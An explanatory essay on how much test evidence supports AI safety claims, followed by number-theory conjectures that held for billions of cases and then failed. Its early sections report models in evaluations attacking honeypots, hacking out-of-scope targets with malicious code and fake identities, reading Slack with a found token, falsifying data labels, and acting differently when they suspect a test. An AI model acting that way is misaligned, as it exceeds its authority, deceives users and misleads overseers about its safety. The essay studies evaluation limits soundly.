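# How much behavioural evidence from sampled conditions should count toward AI safety claims

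## What is being inferred when a tested AI model is called safe?

Before they release a large AI model, companies test it with prompts, tasks and simulated workplaces, and publish the results in a document called a system card. Most of their conclusions about safety rest on this *behavioural evidence*, meaning what the model did in tests rather than what is known of its internal workings. They have good reason to rely on it, because asking a model about its values tells us little about how it will act. As Petrova and Burden (2026) point out in *Pressure Reveals Character*, a model may correctly call honesty important and still lie to avoid admitting an error. Their benchmark has 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from flattery to resisting shutdown. The best of the 24 models they tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet (since superseded), passed 90% of the scenarios.

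Any set of tests is finite, and after release people use the model in conditions that no tester tried. Judging the model safe enough to release therefore requires an inference from the tested conditions to the untested ones, and that inference can be good or bad.

### The step in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, alongside what was then the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. One of its tests was prompted by an incident in which earlier OpenAI models, while working on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark named ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the test, OpenAI took a set of the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a secret string (the "flag"), and planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure as a honeypot. Reaching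 the honeypot takes substantial effort, so a model is unlikely to do so by accident, and a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often its legitimate attempts fail.

At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of cases, so in nearly all its runs it failed the task and still didn't take the shortcut.

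OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the zero to support much broader claims. It called Astra "our most aligned model" (*aligned* means, roughly, that it does what its developers and users intend) and said customers could delegate tasks to it "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". But the testers had only seen Astra leave two planted services alone during unusually hard hacking problems. A customer wants to know whether Astra will stay within its authority while it handles the customer's email and accounts. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in the card itself, writing that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings". It expanded its cautions on this point on September 9, six days after publication.

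Another test in the same card illustrates the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put Astra into simulations of difficult hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the challenge, for example by writing malicious code for an open-source project or inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. (Other language models simulated all of this, and no real system was within reach.) When the testers reworded the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's measured rate of going out of scope when it fails at a hacking task is therefore 0%, 12% or 0.4%, depending on the conditions. UK AISI also notes that Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated,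 and nobody yet knows how much that influenced the attacks.

Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which counted against release. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that Astra's better record than Sol's at respecting restrictions made the company "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". That comparison does not show that Astra was safe enough to release, because Astra could be much better than Sol and still not be good enough.

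OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller related model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of their system card, reports that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. A developer can also change its conclusion for reasons outside its test suite. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment in Claude Fable 5.1 as low rather than very low, following disclosures of incidents.

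### Three kinds of claim

"Safe" can refer to claims of very different strength, and three terms help to distinguish them. The *sampled conditions* are the prompts, tasks and settings in which testers ran the model. The *test distribution* is the pool from which they drew those conditions, including how often each kind occurs in it. A condition is *out of distribution* if it never appears in the tests, or appears far less often than in real use.

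The most modest claim is a *rate claim about the sampled conditions*: in conditions like those tested, failures are rarer than some stated frequency. The largest alignment test in the Astra card supports such a claim. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn from each conversation and had Astra write a new one, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) at severity 3 or higher, the level for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 such flags.

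A claim of this kind needs a large enough, roughly random sample of the cases it covers and a reliable way to notice failures. OpenAI's sample may not be typical of all Codex work, because it could use only tasks whose conversation and files it could reconstruct. The flags also come from one model judging another's behaviour, and such monitors miss some failures. Small samples can also miss rare failures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task and caught it falsifying data labels in 17 runs. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, it would most likely have caught none.

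Release usually depends on something stronger, a *rate claim about different conditions*. Failures have to stay rare for other users, with other tools, on tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Here a bigger sample of the old kind stops helping. Suppose that 1% of real use falls in conditions the tests never touched. Write *r* for the failure rate in the tested conditions and *u* for the rate in the untested ones. The overall rate is then

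0.99 × *r* + 0.01 × *u*

and more testing of the old kind pins down *r* while leaving *u* where it was. Take 0.063% for *r* and 12% for *u*. These are the figures from the Codex simulation and the first UK AISI test, and since those tests count different kinds of failure the sum is only an illustration. The overall rate comes to about 0.18%, almost three times the tested rate, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the 1% of use that nobody sampled.

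A claim about the rate of a behaviour in new conditions needs either samples from those conditions or some reason to think the behaviour carries over to them. OpenAI offers a little evidence that it does. It built one test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra cannot have learned its answers in training. In this test, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the tested model fails if it retries something similar or works around the block. Sol failed in 5% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra failed in none. OpenAI says that improvements across its tests, several of them built after training, provide "some evidence of generalization", which seems about right. It also warns that the Codex simulation is more useful as a signal about use inside the company than as a direct measure of safety outside it.

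Petrova and Burden found that models that score well on one category of their benchmark tend to score well on the others, as if the scores reflected a single underlying trait. That is encouraging, but it only shows how models rank against one another within one set of tests. A model near the top of the ranking could still fail badly elsewhere. Petrova and Burden also caution that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in deployment.

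A behaviour that never appears in one test setup can appear in a slightly different one. In the Astra card's simulated office work, Astra caused no service disruptions when it ran without written rules on when to ask the user for approval. With those rules, which are the default for real users, the rate was 0.3%. The difference may well be chance, and the rules slightly lowered Astra's overall rate of bad outcomes, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

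Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is a harder difference to remove. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Apollo Research found it in 50.6% of samples at Astra's highest effort setting. Because of this, and because it had only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, real use is out of distribution even when the task matches the test word for word.

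The strongest claim is a *universal claim*, which must hold in every case, so a single exception refutes it. For example, "Astra never exceeds its authority" is a universal claim, and it is false. In one of the simulated Codex tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation indicated that anyone had allowed this. OpenAI published this example and does not claim that Astra never exceeds its authority.

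In the 54,218 simulated tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised no flags at severity level 4, which covers behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. This is a *clean record*, a series of tests in which the failure looked for never appeared. It does not establish that Astra never behaves this way, though such universal claims are tempting when the failure is grave and nobody has seen it. To establish that, testers would have to try every condition or find an argument that covers all conditions at once, as a mathematical proof does. They cannot try every condition, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different strings of a hundred words, most of them gibberish but all of them possible inputs.

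### The same inference in arithmetic

Mathematicians have long experience with clean records. A *prime* is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. A *conjecture* is a statement proposed as true without a proof. In 1742, Christian Goldbach proposed a version of Goldbach's conjecture in a letter to Leonhard Euler. The modern version is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

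Checking an even number only requires subtracting primes in turn until the result is also prime. For 28, subtracting 2 leaves 26 and subtracting 3 leaves 25, neither of which is prime. Subtracting 5 leaves 23, which is prime, so 28 = 5 + 23 and the conjecture holds for 28. A *counterexample*, a case in which a universal claim fails, would be an even number for which no such subtraction leaves a prime. A single counterexample would disprove the conjecture, even if the conjecture held for every smaller even number.

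By 2013 computer searches had confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, which is about two billion billion cases without an exception. The set of cases in which people have checked a conjecture and found that it holds is its *verified range*. Beyond any verified range there are infinitely many even numbers left. Anyone who passes from "every even number examined is the sum of two primes" to "every even number is" relies on *enumerative induction*: inference from "every case examined has the property" to "every case has it". (Mathematical induction, despite the name, is a method of proof and a different thing.)

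The correspondence with AI testing runs as follows.

| In arithmetic | In AI testing |
|---|---|
| A number | A test condition |
| The verified range | The test suite |
| A counterexample | A failure |
| The conjecture | A universal claim about the model |
| Numbers beyond the verified range | Conditions nobody tried |

In informal online discussions of AI safety, some people have argued that trillions of confirmed cases are only weak evidence for a theorem, since a simple formula may have its first exception at some enormous number. Some conjectures in arithmetic did hold for a very long way and then fail, while mathematicians went on to prove others. It is a separate matter how far either kind of example applies to AI models, which differ from numbers in several ways. In both fields, the question is about the cases nobody has checked. For AI, this means asking how much good behaviour in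 sampled conditions should raise confidence that a model will behave well in conditions nobody sampled, and what makes that evidence stronger or weaker.

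## Why did some conjectures hold for billions of cases and then fail?

Several well-known conjectures in number theory passed every check for decades but turned out to be false. They concern counts of primes, or of numbers sorted by their prime factors, and they failed for the same reason. The Jacobian conjecture, a statement in algebra that a mathematician refuted with an AI model in July 2026, failed for a different reason.

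### Pólya's conjecture

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. If we count repeats, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, an odd number, and 15 = 3 × 5 has two, an even number. The number 1 has none, which counts as even. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, twelve have an odd number of prime factors and eight have an even number. In 1919 George Pólya considered whether, for every n from 2 onward, the numbers from 1 to n include at least as many of the odd kind as the even kind. He cared about this because it would imply the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the zeta function (both explained below).

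Pólya's own evidence for his conjecture covered the numbers up to 1,500 (Humphries, 2011, *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*). Later checks reached 20,000 in 1940 and 600,000 by the time Brian Haselgrove proved the conjecture false in 1958 (Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff, 2008, *Sign changes in sums of the Liouville function*).

Haselgrove disproved the conjecture without finding a specific number where it fails. He used zeros of the zeta function to approximate the lead of the even kind over the odd kind, and looked for a point where the approximation was positive. At a point corresponding to a number near 1.85 × 10^361, it was 0.00495. By an earlier theorem of Albert Ingham, this positive value proved that the even kind takes the lead infinitely often.

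Two years later Sherman Lehman examined the same approximation at smaller numbers and suspected a failure near 905 million. He confirmed one at 906,180,359, where the even kind leads by one. In 1980 Tanaka showed that the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. A 1990s scan of all numbers up to 250 billion found no counterexamples beyond Tanaka's, according to *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function*.

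Haselgrove also disproved a closely related conjecture about the running total of the fractions 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with a plus sign for numbers of the even kind and a minus sign for the odd kind. Paul Turán had shown in 1948 that the Riemann hypothesis would follow if this total stayed positive for large numbers, and by 1953 a computer had checked that it was positive up to 100,000. Borwein and colleagues found that the total first turns negative at 72,185,376,951,205, where it is about −0.00000000000001. Their computation ran on a cluster of machines for 30 nights.

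### The Mertens conjecture

The Mertens conjecture concerns whole numbers that are not divisible by any perfect square above 1. This excludes 12, for example, because it is divisible by 4. Among the remaining numbers up to *x*, *M*(*x*) is the count of those with an even number of prime factors minus the count of those with an odd number. The conjecture is that |*M*(*x*)| < √*x* for every *x* above 1. For any *x* up to a million, the two counts would therefore differ by less than 1,000.

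*Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, by Odlyzko and te Riele, recounts the conjecture's history. In 1885 Thomas Stieltjes told a colleague in a letter that he could prove *M*(*x*)/√*x* stays between two fixed bounds, which he said could probably be +1 and −1. He never published a proof. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a 50-page table of values up to 10,000 and judged it "very probable" that |*M*(*x*)| < √*x*. Von Sterneck extended the table to 5 million and found the values so far within this bound that he proposed halving it, calling |*M*(*x*)| < ½√*x* for *x* above 200 an "extremely probable" law.

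Von Sterneck's version was the first to be disproved, by W. Jurkat in 1960, with very little computation. Later searches found that it first fails at *x* = 7,725,030,629, where *M*(*x*) is 43,947 and ½√*x* is about 43,946.1, so *M*(*x*) exceeds the bound by less than one.

The full bound stood until Odlyzko and te Riele disproved it in 1985. It is the clearest example of a conjecture that held in billions of checked cases but was false. Two other mathematicians had already computed *M*(*x*) for every *x* up to 7.8 billion and found that, apart from some very small numbers, |*M*(*x*)| never exceeded 0.6√*x*, about 40% below the bound. Odlyzko and te Riele proved that *M*(*x*)/√*x* rises above 1.06 infinitely often and drops below −1.009 infinitely often. Their proof doesn't identify any particular *x* where this happens, and they suspected that there is none below 10^20, perhaps not even below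 10^30.

Nobody has since found a specific *x* at which the conjecture fails. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, computed *M*(*x*) for every *x* up to 10^16. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, lowered the upper bound on the first failure from e^(1.017 × 10^29) to e^(1.96 × 10^19), a number with about 8.5 billion billion digits. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) gives the lower figure as the current bound and treats a search for the exact first failure as futile for now.

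### Counting primes

Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that near a large number *t*, roughly one number in ln *t* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln *t* as *t* runs to *x* therefore estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. This estimate is called the *logarithmic integral*, li(*x*), and the true count is written π(*x*). The estimate is very accurate but always seems slightly high. A table in Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races* lists 5,761,455 primes up to 10^8, where the estimate is too high by 753. Up to 10^22 there are about 2 × 10^20 primes, and the estimate is too high by about 1.9 billion.

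According to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014), Gauss checked that π(*x*) < li(*x*) for every *x* up to 3 million and conjectured that it always holds. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the inequality reverses infinitely often, but his method gave no indication of where. In 1933 Stanley Skewes, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, calculated an upper bound of 10^(10^(10^34)) for the first reversal. Lehman reduced this to about 10^1165 in 1966, and the best published bound is now about 1.398 × 10^316.

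Carter Bays and Richard Hudson, whose calculations lowered the upper bound on the first crossing to near 10^316, conjectured that it happens there, but this remains unproved. *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x)−li(x)* (2025) lists weaker candidates near 10^176, 10^179, 10^190, 10^260 and 10^298, which Bays and Hudson also identified. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* proves that at least 10^154 consecutive whole numbers near 10^316 have more primes below them than the estimate gives.

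Something similar happens when we compare the sizes of two groups of primes. Every prime except 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Up to 10,000, 617 primes leave remainder 2 and 611 leave remainder 1. Remainder-1 primes first outnumber remainder-2 primes at 608,981,813,029, which Bays and Hudson discovered on Christmas Day 1976.

The size of the early lead did not predict how long it would last. A similar race compares the odd primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 with those that leave remainder 1. At 10,000, the remainder-3 primes lead by 619 to 609. That is a bigger lead than in the other race at the same point, yet the remainder-1 primes move ahead for the first time at 26,861.

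### What the checks had covered

The table shows how much checking stood behind each conjecture when someone refuted it.

| Conjecture | Checked beforehand up to | Refuted in | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π(*x*) stays below li(*x*) | 3 million (Gauss) | 1914 | Unknown; above 1.39 × 10^17 and below 1.4 × 10^316 |
| Pólya's conjecture | 600,000 | 1958 | 906,150,257 |
| Turán's total stays positive | 100,000 | 1958 | 72,185,376,951,205 |
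| Von Sterneck's half bound | 5 million | 1960 | 7,725,030,629 |
| Mertens conjecture | 7.8 billion | 1985 | Unknown; above 10^16 and below e^(1.96 × 10^19) |

In every row, the conjecture was refuted before anyone had checked every case up to the first failure. Nobody had checked anything like 906 million cases when Haselgrove disproved Pólya's conjecture, though it is often used as an example of a pattern that holds for that many and then fails. A calculation with the zeta function disproved these conjectures, and searches found the exact point of failure later, if at all.

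Confirming cases also kept accumulating after the conjectures were disproved. More than a hundred years after Littlewood's disproof, every value of π(*x*) that anyone has computed exactly still agrees with Gauss's conjecture. Someone who relied only on these checks would have more reason to believe the conjecture today than Gauss had, even though it is false.

### Why the failures come so late

All these counts are sums of waves. The *zeta function* starts out as the sum ζ(*s*) = 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers *s*, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at infinitely many points of the form ½ + *i*γ, where *i* is the square root of −1 and γ is an ordinary number. The smallest positive γ is about 14.13. (The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of interest have real part ½.)

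For the primes, Granville and Martin give this approximation for large *x*, which depends on the Riemann hypothesis:

(li(*x*) − π(*x*)) ÷ (√*x* / ln *x*) ≈ 1 + 2 × [sin(γ₁ ln *x*)/γ₁ + sin(γ₂ ln *x*)/γ₂ + …]

The left side is Gauss's overestimate, rescaled so that it doesn't systematically grow or shrink with *x*. The right side consists of the constant 1 and one wave for each zero. The constant comes from the squares of primes. Bernhard Riemann found that li(*x*) approximates the number of primes up to *x* plus half the number of squares of primes up to *x* (and smaller terms for cubes and higher powers), so the number of primes alone tends to fall short of li(*x*) by about √*x*/ln *x*. Squares also explain why the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 3 lag behind in the race between remainders, since the square of any prime except 3 leaves remainder 1.

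Each wave is periodic in ln *x*, so it completes a cycle every time *x* grows by a fixed factor, which is about 1.56 for the wave from the first zero. That wave is the largest, and it moves the total by at most 2/14.13, or about 0.14. The later waves are faster and smaller.

For π(*x*) to overtake li(*x*), the waves have to add up to less than −1. Even if the lowest-frequency waves all reached their lowest points at the same moment and the rest cancelled out, it would take 21 of them to bring the total below −1. Most of the time the waves are out of step and largely cancel. The left side of the formula must fall below 0 for a crossing, but it lies between 0.71 and 1.39 when calculated from the figures that Granville and Martin tabulate for each power of ten from 10^8 to 10^22.

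The other conjectures have the same structure with different constants and wave heights. Pólya's lead, divided by √*x*, is a constant of about −0.68 plus waves, so the waves have to reach +0.68 before the even kind can lead, and they barely do. The largest lead Borwein and colleagues report is 1,160,327, at a number near 3.5 × 10^14, and it is only 0.06 times that number's square root. The Mertens conjecture has no such constant, so the waves alone must reach +1 or −1 to disprove it.

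The heights of the waves shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so if enough of them line up, their total will exceed any fixed bound. If the values of γ have no whole-number relations among them, any finite set of the waves will eventually come as close to perfect alignment as one likes. Nobody has proved that there are no such relations, though finding one would be a great surprise. Ingham used this argument in 1942 to cast doubt on both Pólya's conjecture and the Mertens conjecture.

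This also explains how mathematicians can disprove a bound at numbers far too large to check by counting. Odlyzko and te Riele computed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits, then looked for a value of ln *x* at which many of the largest waves peak together. A new algorithm had just made this kind of search, a simultaneous approximation problem, practical. They found a point where a weighted average of *M*(*x*)/√*x* was above 1.06, so some of the values must also exceed 1.06. Kim and Nguyen used a better search of the same general kind and found the point behind their record ceiling within half a day on a single processor core.

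The waves very rarely align. Because they run in ln *x*, a fair measure of how rarely gives every factor of ten the same weight. On that scale, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak showed in 1994 that π(*x*) is below li(*x*) about 99.999973% of the time. In the remainder races, the leader is ahead 99.90% of the time for division by 3 and 99.59% of the time for division by 4. These percentages depend on the assumption that the γ's are unrelated and on the Riemann hypothesis, in a generalized form for the remainder races.

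### Three logarithms

Ng (2018), in *The distribution of the summatory function of the Möbius function*, showed that the Mertens ratio *M*(*x*)/√*x* settles into a fixed distribution, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and a further statement about the zeros. Only the ratio's record values grow, while its typical size stays the same, so it is misleading to picture the ratio rising gradually until it reaches the bound.

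The records grow so slowly because large values are so rare. With stronger assumptions, Ng estimated the share of the scale on which the ratio exceeds a value *V*. It shrinks roughly like

exp(−exp(*c* *V*^(4/5)))

for some constant *c*. A rough argument then gives the size of the records. The numbers up to *x* cover a length of ln *x* on the logarithmic scale, so something that happens on a share *p* of the scale should turn up once ln *x* is about 1/*p*. Setting ln *x* equal to exp(exp(*c* *V*^(4/5))) and taking logarithms twice more gives

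ln ln ln *x* ≈ *c* *V*^(4/5)

so the record *V* grows like (ln ln ln *x*)^(5/4). Other mathematicians have proposed different powers, but the proposals that have survived the numerical work all contain the same triple logarithm. So does Littlewood's theorem on how far π(*x*) gets ahead of li(*x*).

The triple logarithm grows without limit, but it is nearly constant over any range that people can check. For *x* = 10^16, ln *x* is 36.8, the logarithm of that is 3.61, and the logarithm of that is 1.28. For *x* = 10^100, the same three steps give 230, 5.44 and 1.69.

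Based on computations, Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune proposed that the Mertens ratio reaches records of about ½√(ln ln ln *x*). Their rule makes the effect of further checking easy to calculate.

| *x* | ln ln ln *x* | Record predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 10^16 | 1.28 | 0.57 |
| 10^100 | 1.69 | 0.65 |
| 10^316 | 1.89 | 0.69 |
| e^(1.96 × 10^19) | 3.79 | 0.97 |

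Hurst's full check goes about as far as the second row, and the predicted record of 0.57 is consistent with the observed ratio, which stays under 0.6. Going on to 10^100 would multiply the number of cases by 10^84 but raise the expected record by only 0.08, leaving it more than a third below the conjecture's limit. Under the rule, the first failure comes when ln ln ln *x* reaches 4.

The rule is probably not quite right. Kim and Nguyen proved that a failure occurs at or before the last row, where the rule predicts a record of only 0.97, and they conclude that their result damages the rule's credibility. The rule had put the first failure at e^(5.15 × 10^23), so its exponent was too large by a factor of at least 26,000. Yet the triple logarithm is 3.79 at the last row and 4 at the predicted failure. Because the triple logarithm grows so slowly, the failures are hard to reach, and they are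 also very hard to locate, since a small error in the rule greatly changes the predicted location.

Even a check of ten million billion cases is a weak test of whether the waves can align, because the quantity that governs the records grows so slowly. It was about 0.97 at a million and had risen only to 1.28 by the end of the check, and it has to reach somewhere near 4.

### The Jacobian conjecture

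The Jacobian conjecture failed at small numbers. It concerns *polynomial maps*, rules that take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²), and another undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²).

The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. Where it is zero, the map flattens or folds space and may send nearby points to the same place. If a map has a polynomial inverse, the determinant must be the same nonzero number everywhere. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its current form in 1939, is that, conversely, any map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. This is easy to prove in one variable, because the graph of a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is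 a straight line. Stephen Smale included the general question in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the coming century.

Some of the evidence for the Jacobian conjecture was stronger than a check of cases, because it consisted of proofs that each covered infinitely many maps. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reviews these proofs. Wang proved the conjecture for maps of degree at most 2 in any number of variables. (The *degree* is the largest number of variables multiplied together in a single term, counting repeats.) Moh proved it for two variables up to degree 100. Others showed that proving it for certain maps of degree 3, in every number of variables, would prove the whole conjecture. The one warning sign was a two-variable map that Pinchuk had built over the real numbers, whose determinant is never zero but which still sends different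 points to the same place. It wasn't a counterexample, because the conjecture only covers maps whose determinant is constant.

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that the model worked on it during the football World Cup final, and that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem. The map takes three variables and has degree 7. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

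- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

Anyone can check the collision by hand. At the first point, *x* and *y* are zero, so the first expression equals *z* = −1/4 and the other two equal 0. At the second point, *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* = −1/2 and 4 + 3*xy* = −1/2. The first expression becomes −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The third point works the same way with some signs reversed.

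The map is easy to check, yet nobody found it in 87 years. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) shows why it was hard to find by counting coefficients. For a map of degree 7 in three variables, the determinant can be a polynomial of degree up to 18, which has 1,330 coefficients. For the determinant to be constant, the 1,329 coefficients other than the constant term must all be zero. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The map consists of three such polynomials, so the fairer comparison may be 1,329 conditions against 360 free coefficients, which is still far too many conditions for a solution to look likely. Tao concludes that brute force would have been very unlikely to find one.

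Once mathematicians had the map, they could see why it exists. The explanation, which Gao describes and which goes back to David Speyer, starts with a curve in the plane and all its tangent lines. Two tangent lines of a parabola pass through any point outside it, and a more complicated curve can have three or more through a typical point. A rule can take a place on the curve and a distance along the tangent line there, and return the point reached. Several inputs then lead to the same output, one for each tangent line through it. Normally such a rule folds space along the curve, where two tangent lines merge, and its determinant is zero there. Alpöge's map has an extra variable and a change of coordinates that exactly cancel the factor responsible for the zero. As the output approaches a place where two inputs would have merged, those inputs go to infinity instead.

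The determinant condition rules out folds at every finite point, and the map has none, but the condition doesn't rule out inputs that escape to infinity. A typical output of the map comes from exactly three inputs.

Counterexamples are plentiful. One day after Alpöge's announcement, Gallagher published an infinite family of them, and Gao gives examples in every number of variables from three upward. In *On mappings with Jacobian one*, Jelonek (2026) considered the set of all maps up to a given degree whose determinant is 1. This set consists of one or more pieces, and he proved that in each piece either every map has an inverse or almost none does. It is not known whether the set for three variables and degree 7 is a single piece, but if it is, nearly every map in it is a counterexample. The conjecture is still open for two variables, and none of the new constructions applies to that case.

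### Late failure and failure in an untested direction

The Mertens conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture illustrate two ways in which a verified range can mislead.

In a *late failure*, the checks vary the right thing, but not by enough. The Mertens conjecture fails at large numbers, and mathematicians did check larger and larger numbers. The verified range looked long because they measured it in cases, but the records depend on ln ln ln *x*, which grows extremely slowly. More checks of the same kind help in principle. Searches eventually reached the first failures of Pólya's conjecture and Turán's total, at 906 million and 72 trillion. No foreseeable search will reach the first failure for the Mertens conjecture or the prime count.

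In a *failure in an untested direction*, the checks hold something fixed that matters. Moh's theorem went up to degree 100, but only for two variables. Wang's theorem allowed any number of variables and stopped at degree 2. Alpöge's counterexample has three variables and degree 7, so neither theorem covered it, and extending Moh's theorem to degree 1,000 would not have reached it. The map is small, with no coefficient larger than 12 when multiplied out.

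Late failures and failures in an untested direction call for different remedies. To guard against a late failure, researchers need to know which quantity drives it and how far the checks have moved that quantity, which they cannot learn from the number of cases alone. For a failure in an untested direction, they need a list of what every check so far has had in common. In the hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra described earlier, for example, the wording of the instructions about internet access was one such common factor, and no number of further runs with the stricter wording would have shown how the model behaved under the looser one.

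Drawing up the list is the hard part, because people tend to leave out whatever they have never thought of changing. Mathematicians working on the Jacobian conjecture did have the right direction on their list, since they knew that the three-variable case had not been covered, but they lacked a practical way to search it.

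## How often do well-checked conjectures turn out to be false?

Pólya's conjecture, the Mertens conjecture and the others are famous because they failed, so they can't show how common such failures are. The historical record is skewed in other ways too. Once someone proves a conjecture, few people remember how far others had checked it. And when a guess fails at n = 15, whoever made it usually drops it without publishing it.

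The AI-found counterexamples of 2026 are also a selected list. On May 20 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than *n* (more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above 0). The Jacobian counterexample followed in July. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, objects that such announcements don't disclose which other problems the AI systems attempted, so nobody can work out a success rate. The same omission prevents anyone from working out what share of the attempted conjectures were false.

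To estimate how often conjectures turn out to be false, researchers have to choose the list of conjectures first and then report on all of them. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, did this with conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) did it in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* with a random sample from recent mathematics papers.

### 492 conjectures about integer sequences

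The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public catalogue whose contributors often attach conjectures to the sequences they submit. Adamczewski's 492 conjectures come from a Google DeepMind project that Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They started with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS and used the company's Gemini model to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof. Gemini also translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, and DeepMind's own system settled 44 of the remaining 492.

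Adamczewski gave the same conjectures to general-purpose language models with a few simple tools. A conjecture counted as settled only if the model produced a Lean proof of it or of its negation. With $50 to spend on each conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492, or 144 under a second proof checker. With $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random 100.

The two Claude models together settled 153 conjectures, and Adamczewski lists the 100 that cost the most. That list has 76 proofs and 24 disproofs, so the total number of disproofs is between 24 and 77, depending on the other 53 results. Proofs and disproofs are much closer to even in Adamczewski's charts for the random 100, which suggests the total is in the upper part of that range. If the same holds for all 153, most of the 53 cheap results must be disproofs. That would make sense because a single counterexample is often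 quick to find and verify, but the cheap results are also the least trustworthy.

### Where the counterexamples were

One of the 24 listed disproofs is wrong. Of the other 23, 20 give a specific number at which the conjecture fails. Four of these numbers are below 10,000, six are between 10,000 and a million, five are between a million and a billion, and five are larger than that. There is no obvious size at which someone checking cases could have stopped and felt safe. (These are the failures that the models found, and some of the conjectures may fail earlier.)

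In 2014, Thomas Ordowski proposed one of the conjectures that failed late. It concerns the total obtained by adding up the greatest common divisors of *k* and *n* for every *k* from 1 to *n*, and then adding 1. If *n* is prime, the total is 2*n*, which is divisible by *n*. Ordowski conjectured that the total is never divisible by *n* when *n* is composite. For example, the total for 6 is 16, which isn't divisible by 6. The conjecture fails at 23,492,890,653,051 (3 × 37 × 43 × 42,307 × 116,341), where the total is exactly 26 times *n*.

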